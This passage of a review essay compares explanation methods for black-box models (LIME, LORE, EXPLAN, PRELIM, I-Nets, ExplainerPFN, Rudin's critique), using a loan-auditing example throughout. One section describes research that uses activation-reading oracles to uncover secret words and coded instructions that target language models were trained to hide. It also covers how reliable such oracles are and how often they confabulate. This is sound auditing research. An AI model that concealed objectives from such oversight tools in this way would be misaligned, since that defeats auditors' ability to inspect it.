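Lahiri and Edakunni (2020), in *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees*, point out that LIME perturbs tabular data as if the features varied independently. Rasouli and Yu, in *EXPLAN*, object that perturbing data without regard to interactions between features may produce unlikely data points.

Varying features independently can produce impossible applicants. Suppose an applicant is 30 years old and has had credit for 11 years, and that nobody can borrow before turning 18. A 30-year-old can have at most 12 years of credit history. The explainer varies age between 25 and 35 and credit history between 6 and 16 years, uniformly and independently. About 40 percent of the resulting applicants would have had to borrow as minors.

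Suppose also that the bank's model predicts a 10 percent chance of default for every possible applicant in this range. Its training data included no impossible applicants, and it happens to predict a 90 percent chance of default for all of them.

| Age | Years of credit history | Could this person exist? | Predicted chance of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (the real applicant) | 11 | yes | 10% |
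| 33 | 8 | yes | 10% |
| 30 | 13 | no | 90% |
| 26 | 14 | no | 90% |

A linear model fitted to many of these samples, weighted equally, adds about 8 percentage points to the prediction for each additional year of credit history and subtracts the same amount for each additional year of age. Neither feature changes the prediction for people who could exist. The explanation summarizes the model's predictions as well as a linear model can, but the applicant would wrongly conclude that a long credit history counts against them. Weighting by distance doesn't solve the problem, because the impossible 30-year-old with 13 years of credit is closer to the real applicant than the possible 33-year-old with 8.

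### LORE: neighbours from a genetic algorithm

Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) raise a different objection to LIME's random neighbours in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*. LIME generates them without regard to the predictions they receive, so too few may fall near the decision boundary to show where it lies. Their method, LORE, generates neighbours with a genetic algorithm and fits a small decision tree to them.

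LORE starts with many identical copies of the case. In each generation it keeps the fittest copies, swaps feature values between some pairs and replaces some values at random with others from the same feature's observed distribution. A copy's fitness is

1 if the model gives the desired prediction + (1 − distance from the case) − 1 if the copy is identical to the case

One run searches for neighbours with the same prediction as the case and another for neighbours with the opposite prediction. After ten generations, LORE combines the two sets, usually 1,000 neighbours in all, and fits the tree.

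The explanation has two parts. The path the case follows through the tree is a rule that accounts for the prediction. Paths to the opposite prediction are counterfactual rules, which describe what would have to change, and LORE keeps those that need the fewest changes. In one of the researchers' examples, the model refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The rule is that clerks aged 25 or under with an income of up to 900 are refused. LORE keeps the two counterfactuals that need only one change, either an income above 900 or a different occupation, and leaves out two others that need two changes.

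This procedure concentrates the neighbours around the boundary near the case, which helps the tree locate the boundary, but it does less to make them realistic. The algorithm changes values feature by feature, and the fitness score has no penalty for impossible combinations. In the earlier example, a 30-year-old with 13 years of credit would score very well, because this person is close to the applicant and gets the opposite prediction. The resulting LORE explanation for the applicant might be that a credit history of more than 12 years would change the prediction to default, although no 30-year-old can have one that long.

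Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on census incomes, risk scores for criminal defendants (the COMPAS dataset) and German credit records. Their main measure, "fidelity", is an F1 score for the tree's agreement with the model on the generated neighbours used to fit the tree. A second measure, "hit", records whether the tree agrees with the model on the real case.

On the German credit data, LORE's local explanations had a fidelity of 0.988, compared with 0.571 for a single global tree fitted to all the real test cases. These figures aren't directly comparable, because LORE's was measured on generated neighbours and the global tree's on real people. LORE's advantage was much smaller when both were measured on real people. It matched the model 92.5 percent of the time, and the global tree did so 88 percent of the time.

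On the same data, the number of neighbours LORE generated affected how often the tree was right about the real case, but not its fidelity on the generated neighbours. Someone who looked only at that fidelity score would have had no reason to prefer one setting to another.

### EXPLAN: starting from the training distribution

Rasouli and Yu want neighbours that resemble the data used to train or test the model. To build them, their method, EXPLAN, first draws 3,000 samples from the distribution of the training data. It then fits a random forest to the model's predictions on these samples and uses it to estimate how much each feature value contributes to each prediction. Where a sample's value differs from the case's but makes a similar contribution, EXPLAN replaces it with the case's value. This moves the samples closer to the case while keeping the feature contributions similar.

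Next, EXPLAN repeatedly splits the samples for each predicted class into two clusters, keeping the one that contains the case, until a further split would leave fewer than 250 samples. If one class still has fewer samples than the other, EXPLAN makes up the difference with SMOTE, which creates new points on the line between neighbouring ones. Finally, it fits a decision tree and uses the path the case follows as the explanation.

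EXPLAN's first stage uses information about real people that LORE lacks. The later stages could lose some of this information, because EXPLAN replaces values one feature at a time without checking whether the resulting combination is possible.

Rasouli and Yu tested the trees on generated neighbours, as Guidotti and colleagues had done. They also tested each extracted rule on neighbours from the original data, and recorded what share of the neighbours it covered were "classified correctly". The table gives the range across three black-box models for each dataset.

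| Dataset | Method | F1 score on generated neighbours | Rule precision on real neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | LORE | 0.993–0.996 | 0.815–0.894 |
| Census income | EXPLAN | 0.971–0.990 | 0.895–0.966 |
| German credit | LORE | 0.944–0.987 | 0.816–0.879 |
| German credit | EXPLAN | 0.942–0.981 | 0.897–0.950 |
| COMPAS | LORE | 0.974–0.982 | 0.851–0.862 |
| COMPAS | EXPLAN | 0.984–0.988 | 0.898–0.914 |

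LORE scored higher on generated neighbours in five of the nine combinations of dataset and model, but EXPLAN's rules were more precise on real neighbours in all nine. For census income the ranking reversed completely, so a developer who chose a method by its score on generated data would have picked the one that did worse on real people.

The two columns measure slightly different things, which limits how much of the drop can be attributed to the switch to real data. The first is for a whole tree on neighbours with balanced classes, and the second is for a single rule. It is also unclear whether "correctly" means in agreement with the model or with the recorded outcome. Comparing methods within the second column is safer, though LORE's rules are shorter (1.8 conditions on average, against 3.1 for EXPLAN) and cover more people, which makes high precision harder to achieve. Rasouli and Yu offer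 a further explanation, which is that LORE tends to build its neighbourhood by changing only a few features, so its tree learns little about the rest.

### Linear model trees and a generator for every case

Lahiri and Edakunni of American Express go further and train a separate generator for each prediction they explain. Their method trains CTGAN, a generative adversarial network designed for tables, on the 20 training cases most similar to the one being explained. It then generates 500 artificial neighbours, labels them with the black-box model and fits a linear model tree to them, which is a decision tree with a separate linear model in each leaf.

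The tree gives the conditions under which the attributions apply, which an ordinary LIME explanation does not. For one loan applicant, the attributions applied as long as the applicant had opened at least four accounts in the past 24 months and a credit utilization figure was no higher than 81.4. Above that figure, a different linear model applied and different features mattered most.

This is the most direct attempt to learn which combinations of features occur near a case, but the generator has very little data to learn from. Twenty rows can easily omit a combination that is common in the region, and with dozens of features, many relationships among those rows will be coincidences.

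Lahiri and Edakunni measured fidelity on generated neighbours. On four classification tasks, their trees agreed with the model on 98 to 99 percent of the neighbours from their own generator, but the same trees agreed on only 62 to 81 percent of the neighbours LIME produced for the same cases. On three tasks in which the model predicts a number, the error was also higher on LIME's neighbours. For forest fires, it rose from about half a standard deviation of the model's predictions to more than 14 standard deviations.

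Lahiri and Edakunni also ran the reverse test, using CTGAN's neighbours to test LIME's linear models. These models agreed with the black-box model on 88 to 93 percent of LIME's own neighbours and on 72 to 97 percent of CTGAN's. Because agreement held up better after the switch for LIME's models than for the linear model trees, Lahiri and Edakunni conclude that CTGAN represents the neighbourhood better and with less noise.

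The figures also suggest that CTGAN's neighbours were easier to predict. On a task about forged banknotes, LIME's linear model scored 97 percent on them and 88 percent on the neighbours it was fitted to. CTGAN's neighbours could be easier because they are realistic, or because they are too much alike. Almost any surrogate would score highly on 500 near-copies of the applicant. The experiment can't separate these two possibilities, because neither set of neighbours consists of real people. It does show that a surrogate can be almost perfect on one plausible-looking neighbourhood and wrong on a fifth to more than a third of another around the same case.

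### ILLUME: explaining without a generated neighbourhood

LIME, LORE and the linear model trees all date from 2020 or earlier. Some of LORE's creators have since developed a method that generates no neighbours. In *Explanations Go Linear*, Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues (2025) attribute the instability and misleading behaviour of local explainers mainly to the biases and sampling variability that generating neighbours introduces. Their alternative, ILLUME, learns from existing cases and the black-box model's predictions on them.

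ILLUME trains one neural network that gives each case its own set of linear weights. These weights turn the case's features into a smaller number of new features, *z*, and a single simple surrogate, such as a logistic regression, predicts the model's output from *z* for all cases. Because each new feature is a weighted sum of the original features, ILLUME can convert the surrogate's coefficients back into attributions for the original features. The attribution per unit of original feature *j* is the sum of β*ᵣW*ⱼ*ᵣ* over all *r*, where β*ᵣ* is the surrogate's coefficient for new feature *r* and *W*ⱼ*ᵣ* is the case's weight linking *j* to *r*. Training also pushes similar cases towards similar weights, so that they get similar explanations.

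Piaggesi and colleagues tested the attributions on artificial classifiers whose logic they knew. They scored each method by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the attributions have exactly the right proportions and 0 when they are unrelated to the right ones. With four features, ILLUME scored 0.588, LIME 0.420 and SHAP 0.303. With 16 relevant features and 48 irrelevant ones, their scores were 0.077, 0.054 and 0.030 respectively, too low for any of the three to be much use.

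On 18 real datasets, ILLUME gave similar cases much more similar rules than LORE did (0.505 against 0.225, on a scale where 1 means identical). LIME's attributions were slightly more stable than ILLUME's, so generated neighbours do not always make explanations erratic.

ILLUME avoids impossible neighbours, but to use it the auditor would need the records that the bank wants to keep private. If the bank instead trained it on synthetic applications from a good generator, the auditor would again have to ask whether those applications are realistic enough.

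### PRELIM: rules from an enlarged dataset

Local methods use synthetic inputs to explain one prediction at a time. Arzamasov, Jochum and Böhm (2021), in *Pedagogical Rule Extraction to Learn Interpretable Models*, use them to learn rules for a whole population. A small tree fitted to a few hundred patients is often inaccurate, while a stronger model fitted to the same patients may do better but be unreadable. Their framework, PRELIM, tries to transfer some of the stronger model's accuracy to readable rules:

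1. Take a small real dataset with known outcomes.
2. Train a strong model on it, either a random forest or boosted trees.
3. Fit a generator to the same rows.
4. Generate many new rows and label them with the strong model.
5. Learn a tree or a set of rules from the real and new rows together.

Arzamasov and colleagues designed PRELIM so that its third step could use any generator, which let them compare generators from earlier research. They ran it on 30 public datasets, starting from 100 or 400 real rows and repeating each experiment with 25 different splits of the data. For decision trees, they enlarged the training set to 100,000 rows. They tested every result on held-out real rows, measuring both accuracy on the true outcomes and fidelity to the strong model. Because it used real rows for testing, their study is a much better test of the realistic-samples view than the experiments that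 scored surrogates on generated neighbours.

They also kept the rules readable, for example by limiting some trees to eight leaves. Almost every generator improved the accuracy of trees that could grow freely. But when the researchers limited or tuned the number of leaves and started from 400 real rows, several generators tended to make the trees worse than ones fitted to the real rows alone. These included uniform sampling and drawing each feature separately from its estimated distribution, which is close to what TREPAN does. Unrealistic queries seem to do less harm to a large tree, which can describe the model's behaviour in empty regions without giving up detail elsewhere.

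Four generators consistently helped, and all of them stay close to the real rows:

- KDE (kernel density estimation) picks a real row and shifts its values by small random amounts.
- KDEB picks a random point inside a ball around a real row.
- MUNGE changes about half of a row's values, by amounts that depend on the distance to the row's nearest neighbour.
- SMOTE places a point between a row and one of its five nearest neighbours.

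None of these methods has to model how features depend on one another, because a row that differs only slightly from a real applicant's will usually keep the relationships in that applicant's record.

With KDE, the trees closed 20 to 60 percent of the accuracy gap between an ordinary small tree and the strong model. But in tests with 400 real rows, a random forest as the strong model and trees of tuned size, PRELIM improved accuracy in 479 of 750 runs and reduced it in 207.

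The generator's effect is clearest in the experiments on subgroup discovery, which looks for a single rule that picks out a large group with an unusual outcome. The researchers scored each rule by multiplying the share of cases it covers by how far the group's outcome rate exceeds the overall rate. If 20 percent of all borrowers default, a rule that covers 20 percent of borrowers, 60 percent of whom default, scores 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 percent. The table gives average scores on real test rows for one of the two rule-finding algorithms, with boosted trees as the strong model.

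| Source of the additional rows | Score from 100 real rows | Score from 400 real rows |
|---|---|---|
| No additional rows | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Uniform sampling | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| Mixture of Gaussians, as used by Bastani and colleagues | 6.7 | 7.6 |
| Each feature sampled separately, much as in TREPAN | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| The same real rows, relabelled by the strong model | 7.7 | 9.0 |
| KDE | 7.9 | 9.1 |
| Other real rows, labelled by the strong model | 8.2 | 9.3 |

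For the bottom row, the researchers took real rows from outside the small sample, hid their outcomes and let the strong model label them. This gives a rough idea of what a perfect generator could achieve. This approach did best even though it never supplied more rows than KDE did. The result is the clearest support in the study for the view that realism matters, and Arzamasov and colleagues take it as evidence that a generator should capture the joint distribution of the features accurately.

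In the same table, relabelling the original rows without generating new ones achieved about half of KDE's improvement, so the synthetic inputs themselves contributed only the rest. Relabelling helped because it replaced yes-or-no outcomes with the strong model's probabilities, which carry more information about borderline cases.

Arzamasov and colleagues got almost the same results when they learned decision trees from the generated rows alone as when they included the real rows. They conclude that an organization could share a dataset made with KDE and boosted trees instead of its private records. This is encouraging for the auditor, because someone who never sees a real row can learn a small tree that works about as well on real people.

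The privacy half of that conclusion is much less well supported. The researchers measured how accurate the trees were, but not what the shared rows would reveal. When KDE expands 100 real rows to 100,000, it makes about a thousand slightly altered copies of each. If the data has many features, these copies form separate clusters, and a recipient who averaged one cluster would get something very close to a real customer's record. KDE's rows are so useful for learning rules because they are close to real ones, but that closeness also makes them risky to publish.

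PRELIM needs labelled real data from the start to train both the generator and the strong model, so a bank could use it but an auditor with no records could not. The datasets were also simpler than most loan files. The experiments covered only two-class problems and excluded every categorical feature, such as occupation or purpose of loan, along with numerical features that had fewer than 20 distinct values. Shifting a value slightly makes sense for an income but has no obvious meaning for an occupation. The diffusion and language models that now generate mixed tables can handle categorical features, but PRELIM's experiments did not include these models.

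## The view that an explainer can be trained on synthetic problems

LIME, TREPAN and PRELIM all fit a new surrogate to each model, so each time they need suitable inputs, which the auditor doesn't have. Supporters of learned explainers propose training one explainer in advance on thousands of invented prediction problems. It could then explain the bank's model in a single step.

The best argument for this approach is that developers know everything about a problem they have invented. They can measure an explanation's fidelity on the cases the artificial model was trained on, which the auditor can't do for the bank's model, and they can train the explainer to score well on that measure. They can also compute the correct attributions, because they can run the artificial model as often as the calculation requires.

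What an explainer learns on synthetic problems may carry over to real ones, because a neural network's weights depend on where its training data lay. An explainer trained on the weights and training data of thousands of networks might be able to infer from a new network's weights which regions matter. Random queries don't supply this information, because a model returns predictions for impossible applicants as well as real ones.

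### Interpretation Nets

Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, put this idea into practice. Their Interpretation Net, or I-Net, is a neural network that takes the weights of another network as its input and returns a decision tree. They train it in three stages:

1. They generate many artificial datasets. For each feature, they pick a type of distribution at random (uniform, normal, gamma, beta or Poisson) and draw values from two versions of it with different parameters. They label half the rows 0 and the other half 1.
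2. They train a network on each dataset and record its weights. They leave out datasets that a straight boundary could separate, because those are too easy.
3. They train the I-Net on the recorded weights. It produces a tree for each network, and they score the tree by how well it matches the network on that network's own training cases.

Nobody has to supply a correct tree in the third stage. For a network with *M* training cases, the I-Net's training minimizes

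L = −(1/*M*) Σ [*r*ⱼ log *g*(*x*ⱼ) + (1 − *r*ⱼ) log(1 − *g*(*x*ⱼ))]

where *r*ⱼ is the network's prediction for case *x*ⱼ, rounded to 0 or 1, and *g*(*x*ⱼ) is the probability of class 1 according to the tree. A case adds about 0.1 to the sum if the tree gives the network's prediction a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the tree gives it 0.1. The sum runs over the network's own training cases, so a tree gains nothing by matching the network in empty regions.

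The tree has a fixed shape, so a network can output it as a list of numbers. For each test in the tree, the I-Net gives every feature a score and a threshold. The tree then tests the feature with the highest score, using that feature's threshold. Marton and colleagues use separate thresholds because a sensible value for one feature may be meaningless for another.

To use an I-Net, the auditor would need the network's weights from the bank, but no customer records. The I-Net takes the weights as one flat list, so it only works for networks of the size it was built for and can't explain other kinds of model, such as boosted trees.

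In a demonstration with two features, the I-Net's tree agreed with a network on 99.8 percent of its data, while the best tree fitted to random queries agreed on 36.2 percent. The network was new to the I-Net, but the network's data came from the same generator as the training problems, so this was a favourable test.

Marton and colleagues then trained a network on each of eight public datasets, mostly from banking and medicine, and compared the I-Net's tree with trees fitted to 10,000 artificial queries. The queries came from the I-Net's own data generator, a uniform distribution or a normal distribution. Using more queries did not help. The table shows average fidelity on held-out real cases, in percent.

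| Type of tree | I-Net | Queries from the I-Net's generator | Uniform queries | Normal queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.19 | 73.20 | 72.75 | 59.70 |
| Soft | 92.10 | 76.09 | 82.82 | 51.27 |

A soft tree weighs all the features together at each test and calculates a probability of taking each branch. It can match a network more closely than an ordinary tree of the same depth, but it is harder to read.

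### What a constant prediction would score

These averages favour the I-Net, but Marton and colleagues do not report how a surrogate that gives everybody the same prediction would have scored. That comparison mattered for the BBVA mortgage tree.

Their results let us roughly reconstruct the score from predicting one class for everybody. On any one dataset, all surrogates that predict the same class for everybody must get the same score, so a repeated score may indicate such surrogates. On the diagnostic breast cancer dataset, soft trees fitted to normal queries scored 28.57 percent in all ten trials, and so did the ordinary tree from an older version of the I-Net. If these trees all predicted one class for everybody, predicting the other class would have scored 71.43 percent. Scores repeat in a similar way on three more datasets. On the credit-card default dataset, a tree that predicted default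 for almost everybody agreed with the network 25.3 percent of the time, so predicting repayment for everybody would have scored about 74.7 percent.

The last column below rests on this reasoning and not on a reported measurement. All the trees are ordinary ones.

| Dataset | I-Net | Best result from queries | Constant prediction (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic survival | 95.51 | 86.29 | unclear |
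| Medical insurance | 82.71 | 90.75 | unclear |
| Breast cancer (original) | 97.10 | 83.62 | 68.12 |
| Breast cancer (diagnostic) | 80.36 | 56.43 | 71.43 |
| Heart disease | 73.33 | 85.67 | 60.00 |
| Cervical cancer | 84.71 | 71.88 | 84.71 |
| House loans | 100.00 | 96.89 | unclear |
| Credit-card default | 75.80 | 74.76 | about 74.7 |

On the original breast cancer data, the I-Net beat a constant prediction by 29 points, so it had found something real about the network. On cervical cancer it probably did no better than a constant prediction, and on credit-card default it gained about one point. The trees fitted to queries look even worse. On two of the datasets, none of the three kinds of query produced trees that matched a constant prediction on average, so the I-Net beat only very weak competitors there.

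The soft trees' advantage also depends on a few datasets. With uniform queries, fidelity fell to 43.29 percent on cervical cancer and 38.77 percent on credit-card default, far below what a constant prediction would score. On the other six datasets, fidelity averaged 96.75 percent with uniform queries and 94.60 percent with the I-Net. Each of the I-Net's scores was identical across the ten trials because only the queries changed. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how much retraining the network on the same data would change the I-Net's tree.

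Marton and colleagues also measured how the choice of artificial problems affects fidelity. In the older version of the method, they drew a random function of the kind the I-Net was meant to return, such as a small tree, and used it to label uniformly distributed inputs. They then trained a network on the labeled inputs. This made the I-Net's task easy during training, because a small tree could describe what each network had learned. But on the real datasets, the ordinary trees from this version had an average fidelity of 50.66 percent, compared with 86.19 percent after the researchers switched to more varied distributions. Soft trees improved less, from 86.40 to 92.10 percent.

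Variety may not explain all of the improvement, because the researchers changed the source of the labels at the same time as the distribution of the inputs. Some of the gain may also be less impressive than it looks. On the diagnostic breast cancer data, fidelity rose by 52 points, but switching from one constant prediction to the other would have added 43. Still, with the same method and the same networks to explain, a different set of synthetic problems turned a mostly useless explainer into a fairly good one.

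### ExplainerPFN

Suppose a regulator has a log of past loan applications and the prediction each one received, but the bank keeps its model's weights secret and doesn't allow queries. *ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) presents an explainer for this situation that estimates Shapley values from the applications and predictions alone.

The Shapley value of feature *j* is the average change in the model's expected prediction when the value of *j* becomes known:

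φⱼ = Σ [|*S*|! (*m* − |*S*| − 1)! / *m*!] · (E[*f*(*x*) | *S* and *j* known] − E[*f*(*x*) | *S* known])

Here *m* is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set *S* of features that does not include *j*. Suppose a model predicts an average default risk of 20 percent. For one applicant, knowing only their income raises the expected prediction to 30 percent, knowing only their late payments raises it to 50 percent, and knowing both raises it to 70 percent. Late payments add 30 points if they come first and 40 if they come after income, so their Shapley value is the average, 35 points. The value for income is 15 points. The two values add up to 50 points, the difference between this applicant's prediction and the average prediction.

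An exact calculation needs the model's predictions for many combinations of features, and the regulator can't get them. ExplainerPFN learns from artificial problems for which Fonseca and Stoyanovich have done the calculation. Each problem starts with a random causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables influence which. Random noise passes along the arrows through functions such as logarithms, sine waves and steps to produce a table of data. Fonseca and Stoyanovich choose some variables as features and one as the outcome, and discard the rest. They train a small neural network to predict the outcome, then compute the Shapley values for its predictions, exactly if there are few features and approximately otherwise.

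ExplainerPFN was trained on hundreds of thousands of datasets generated this way. It builds on TabPFN, a model that learns from synthetic tables how to make predictions for new tables without further training. For each attribution, ExplainerPFN outputs a probability distribution over possible values and uses the mean as its estimate. A final step adjusts the estimates so that each applicant's attributions add up to the difference between the prediction for that applicant and the average prediction.

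Fonseca and Stoyanovich estimate the attributions that would be most typical of their synthetic problems, given the regulator's table. They don't claim to recover the Shapley values of the bank's model, because different models can make the same predictions but have different Shapley values.

ExplainerPFN was tested on 11 public datasets with 4 to 10 features by comparing its attributions with SHAP values computed from the actual model. When the model was a random forest, the correlation ranged from 0.098 on a dataset about national flags to 0.897 on one about forged banknotes, with a median of 0.443. For a neural network, the range was similar and the median was 0.463.

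Fonseca and Stoyanovich call these results competitive because the methods they compared against were given between two and ten of the model's actual SHAP explanations. But a TabPFN model given ten did better than ExplainerPFN on seven of the 11 datasets with the random forest and on eight with the neural network. A regulator who could persuade the bank to release even ten explanations would usually get better results by learning from those.

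The dataset most like the auditor's problem is German credit, where the correlation was 0.160 for the random forest and 0.213 for the neural network. Fonseca and Stoyanovich also checked whether ExplainerPFN and SHAP picked the same two features as most important, out of seven. They divided the number of features both methods picked by the number at least one picked, so complete agreement scores 1 and choosing two features at random scores 0.206 on average. ExplainerPFN scored 0.118 for the random forest and 0.170 for the neural network, both worse than random choice.

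In a case study on public health insurance in Alabama, ExplainerPFN usually got the direction of each feature's effect right, but it overstated the contribution of age. A regulator checking for age discrimination might have concluded that the model relied on age more than it did. Fonseca and Stoyanovich report that misjudging the relative size of features' contributions is a general weakness of the explainer. They recommend using it to decide which models need closer examination, not as a substitute for explanations computed with access to the model.

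ExplainerPFN did consistently well on new artificial datasets but much less consistently on real ones. Fonseca and Stoyanovich conclude that their generator doesn't yet capture some of the complexity of real tables. Accuracy also fell as the number of features grew, while the number of rows mattered less. The real datasets had at most 10 features, whereas the BBVA mortgage model used 19.

### Language models that describe activations

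I-Nets and ExplainerPFN explain models that make predictions from tables. Other researchers train explainers for language models, which are much larger and do much more than sort cases into two classes. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which can contain information that never appears in its answers. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English.

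The question to the oracle contains placeholder symbols. Where the oracle has an activation **h** at a placeholder, Karvonen and colleagues add an activation **v** from the target model, rescaled to the same length:

**h**′ = **h** + ‖**h**‖ · **v**/‖**v**‖

The oracle then answers as it would any other question. It starts as a copy of the target's base model, which makes the target's activations easier for it to use.

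Karvonen and colleagues train each oracle on about a million examples of three kinds, and only some of the text is synthetic:

- Artificial conversations in which a hidden instruction gives an assistant a personality or a rule, such as talking like a pirate. The questions are about the instruction.
- Seven existing classification datasets, such as film reviews, reworded as yes-or-no questions about the text.
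- Passages from ordinary documents and chats. The oracle has to predict up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) that come before or after the activations it receives.

The developers know the right answer to every question because they have the text that produced the activations. But these activations all come from the base model, while an auditor would want to examine models that someone has since trained further, perhaps to hide something.

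The main tests therefore used models altered by other training. In one test, the target model gave hints about a secret word but never said it. An oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier technique for examining a model's internals. In another, the target followed a coded instruction without revealing it, and the oracle identified the instruction 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier technique. Oracles could also extract some facts about invented people that the targets had learned in further training. For three open models, accuracy rose from about 5 percent without oracle training to about 14 percent with it, and for Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35 percent.

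A skill learned on simple questions transferred to models unlike any in the training data, which is the best evidence for learned explainers in this section. Variety again seems to have helped. Karvonen and colleagues kept the number of examples at 400,000 but replaced some of the questions with the task of predicting nearby text, and most scores improved. Using all million examples improved them further. Still, the oracle named the right word only 21 percent of the time, and Karvonen and colleagues note that it often answers even when it has little basis to.

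### How to tell a good description from a bad one

An auditor could use an explainer that is often wrong if they could tell which answers to trust. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested several methods for doing this on the secret-word task, using four oracles and 20 secret words, with 6,000 samples for each oracle and method.

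The simplest way to measure the oracle's confidence is to ask it for a rating from 0 to 100. Another is to ask the original question 20 times with some randomness and use the share of answers that agree. The table gives the probability that a correct answer receives a higher confidence score than an incorrect one, so a value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Oracle | Correct in its own words | Correct when choosing from 20 words | Stated confidence | Agreement among 20 answers |
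|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 64.6% | 0.516 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 53.3% | 0.404 | 0.851 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 59.0% | 0.500 | 0.724 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 55.0% | 0.531 | 0.887 |

For all four oracles, stated confidence was no use in telling right answers from wrong ones. Gemma-2-9B gave "100" almost every time, and Qwen3.6-27B was on average more confident when it was wrong. Agreement was much more informative. It was also better calibrated, differing from the actual share of correct answers by an average of 6 to 18 percentage points, compared with 56 to 78 for stated confidence.

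Accuracy also rose sharply when Torrielli and colleagues made the oracle choose from the list of 20 possible words. Most wrong answers had been generic words such as "secret" or "password", which the list ruled out. The oracles therefore had access to more information than they expressed in their own words. But an auditor looking for an unknown objective has no such list. Torrielli and colleagues also chose which of the target's layers to read by testing where three of the oracles were most accurate, and that test requires knowing the answers in advance.

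Unlike a secret word, a longer description can mix true and invented details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in a related kind of explainer, the Natural Language Autoencoder. One part of it describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training starts with descriptions that another language model has written for activations from real web text, then rewards descriptions that allow a more accurate reconstruction.

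Lek and colleagues used a language model to split each description into separate claims and compare them with the text that produced the activation. In four autoencoders released by Anthropic, between 76 and 93 percent of the claims the researchers could assess were unsupported by the text or contradicted it. In one example from an autoencoder for the Qwen model, the text gave a singer's real name, but the description gave several other names, all wrong.

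The same descriptions contained enough information for a language model that saw nothing else to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. An invented name may still help on this test, because it indicates that the passage is about somebody's real name. The training reward has the same weakness, since it favours anything that helps reconstruct the activation, whether or not it is true.

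When Lek and colleagues trained three autoencoders themselves, the share of unsupported claims rose by up to 11 percentage points as reconstruction improved, ending between 78 and 84 percent. Most of the problem must therefore have been present by the end of the first stage, when the explainer had only learned to imitate written descriptions. Their method, Flow-NLA, rewards descriptions that help remove noise from an activation. It reduced the share to between 61 and 73 percent while keeping most of the useful information.

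These percentages shouldn't be applied to Activation Oracles, which are trained differently and usually give short answers to specific questions. Some claims that the text doesn't support may still be true of the activation, because they may describe something the model had inferred. This is less likely to explain names that the text contradicts. An auditor who reads a fluent paragraph about a model's internals can't tell from the wording which details came from the activation.

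### What the training problems take for granted

A learned explainer relies on the assumption that the model it is given resembles the ones it trained on. ExplainerPFN makes this assumption explicit, because its estimate is an average over artificial problems that fit the table. Suppose that, for a certain applicant, late payments had an attribution of 0.4 in 80 percent of the problems that fit the bank's table, and 0 in the other 20 percent, where the model ignored late payments. The estimate would be 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32. If the developers had generated the two kinds of problem in the opposite proportions, the estimate would be 0.08, even though the bank's model and its predictions would be the same.

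ExplainerPFN's probability distribution would at least show that two answers were possible. But the probabilities depend on the same proportions, and they leave out any kind of model the developers didn't think to generate.

The I-Net rests on a similar but less visible assumption. Its generator chooses each feature's distribution independently, so it can't express rules such as that a 30-year-old can't have 13 years of credit history. A network trained on real applicants may have weights that reflect many such rules. Karvonen and colleagues did not train Activation Oracles to express uncertainty, which in effect assumes that the activations contain an answer to every question.

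Supporters of learned explainers would reply that training on a wider range of problems is the remedy, and the experiments with I-Nets and Activation Oracles support them. ExplainerPFN is a reason for caution, because its accuracy became erratic on real tables even though its causal graphs were numerous and varied. The range of problems is also harder to inspect than a set of queries. An auditor who invents a million applicants can look through them and notice that many are impossible, but the problems used to train an explainer don't appear in its explanations. Marton and colleagues and Fonseca and Stoyanovich have published the code that generates their problems, but an auditor who examines it would still need to know something about the bank's customers to judge whether those problems resemble the bank's.

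## The view that explanations need real data or a simpler model

People who distrust learned explanations may distrust the artificial inputs or the surrogates themselves. If the bank had a perfect generator, so that Q matched P exactly, someone who distrusted only the inputs would be satisfied. Someone who distrusted surrogates would still object, as much as they would to a surrogate fitted to real records.

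### Rudin's case against surrogates

Rudin (2018), the best-known critic of surrogates, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a surrogate is either unnecessary or unreliable. If it always agrees with the black-box model, it can replace that model. If it agrees 90 percent of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and a reader can't tell which ones. She concludes that high-stakes decisions, such as those about parole or medical treatment, should use models that people can read directly.

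The 90 percent example is less worrying when an auditor can query the bank's model. The auditor can submit a particular application and check whether the surrogate gives the same answer as the model. They would miss disagreements only on applications they never see.

Rudin considers it a more important problem that a surrogate can make the same prediction as the model for a different reason, which comparing their predictions doesn't reveal. For example, most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Both are correlated with race in the data she has worked with, so a surrogate could use race to predict such a model's outputs fairly accurately. The surrogate's explanation would then be that the model predicted a defendant's arrest because he is black, even though the model doesn't use race.

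Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use. ProPublica fitted a linear model that depended on race and accused COMPAS of depending on race too, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

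ProPublica made this error even though it used records of real defendants. Artificial queries might have prevented it. If an auditor changes only a defendant's race and the score stays the same, the model does not use race directly for that defendant. But COMPAS is secret, so outsiders couldn't run this test.

Replacing black-box models would cost little if readable ones predicted equally well. Rudin argues that they usually do when the data is a table of meaningful features. Her main example is a model from CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the list of rules with the lowest value of

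share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

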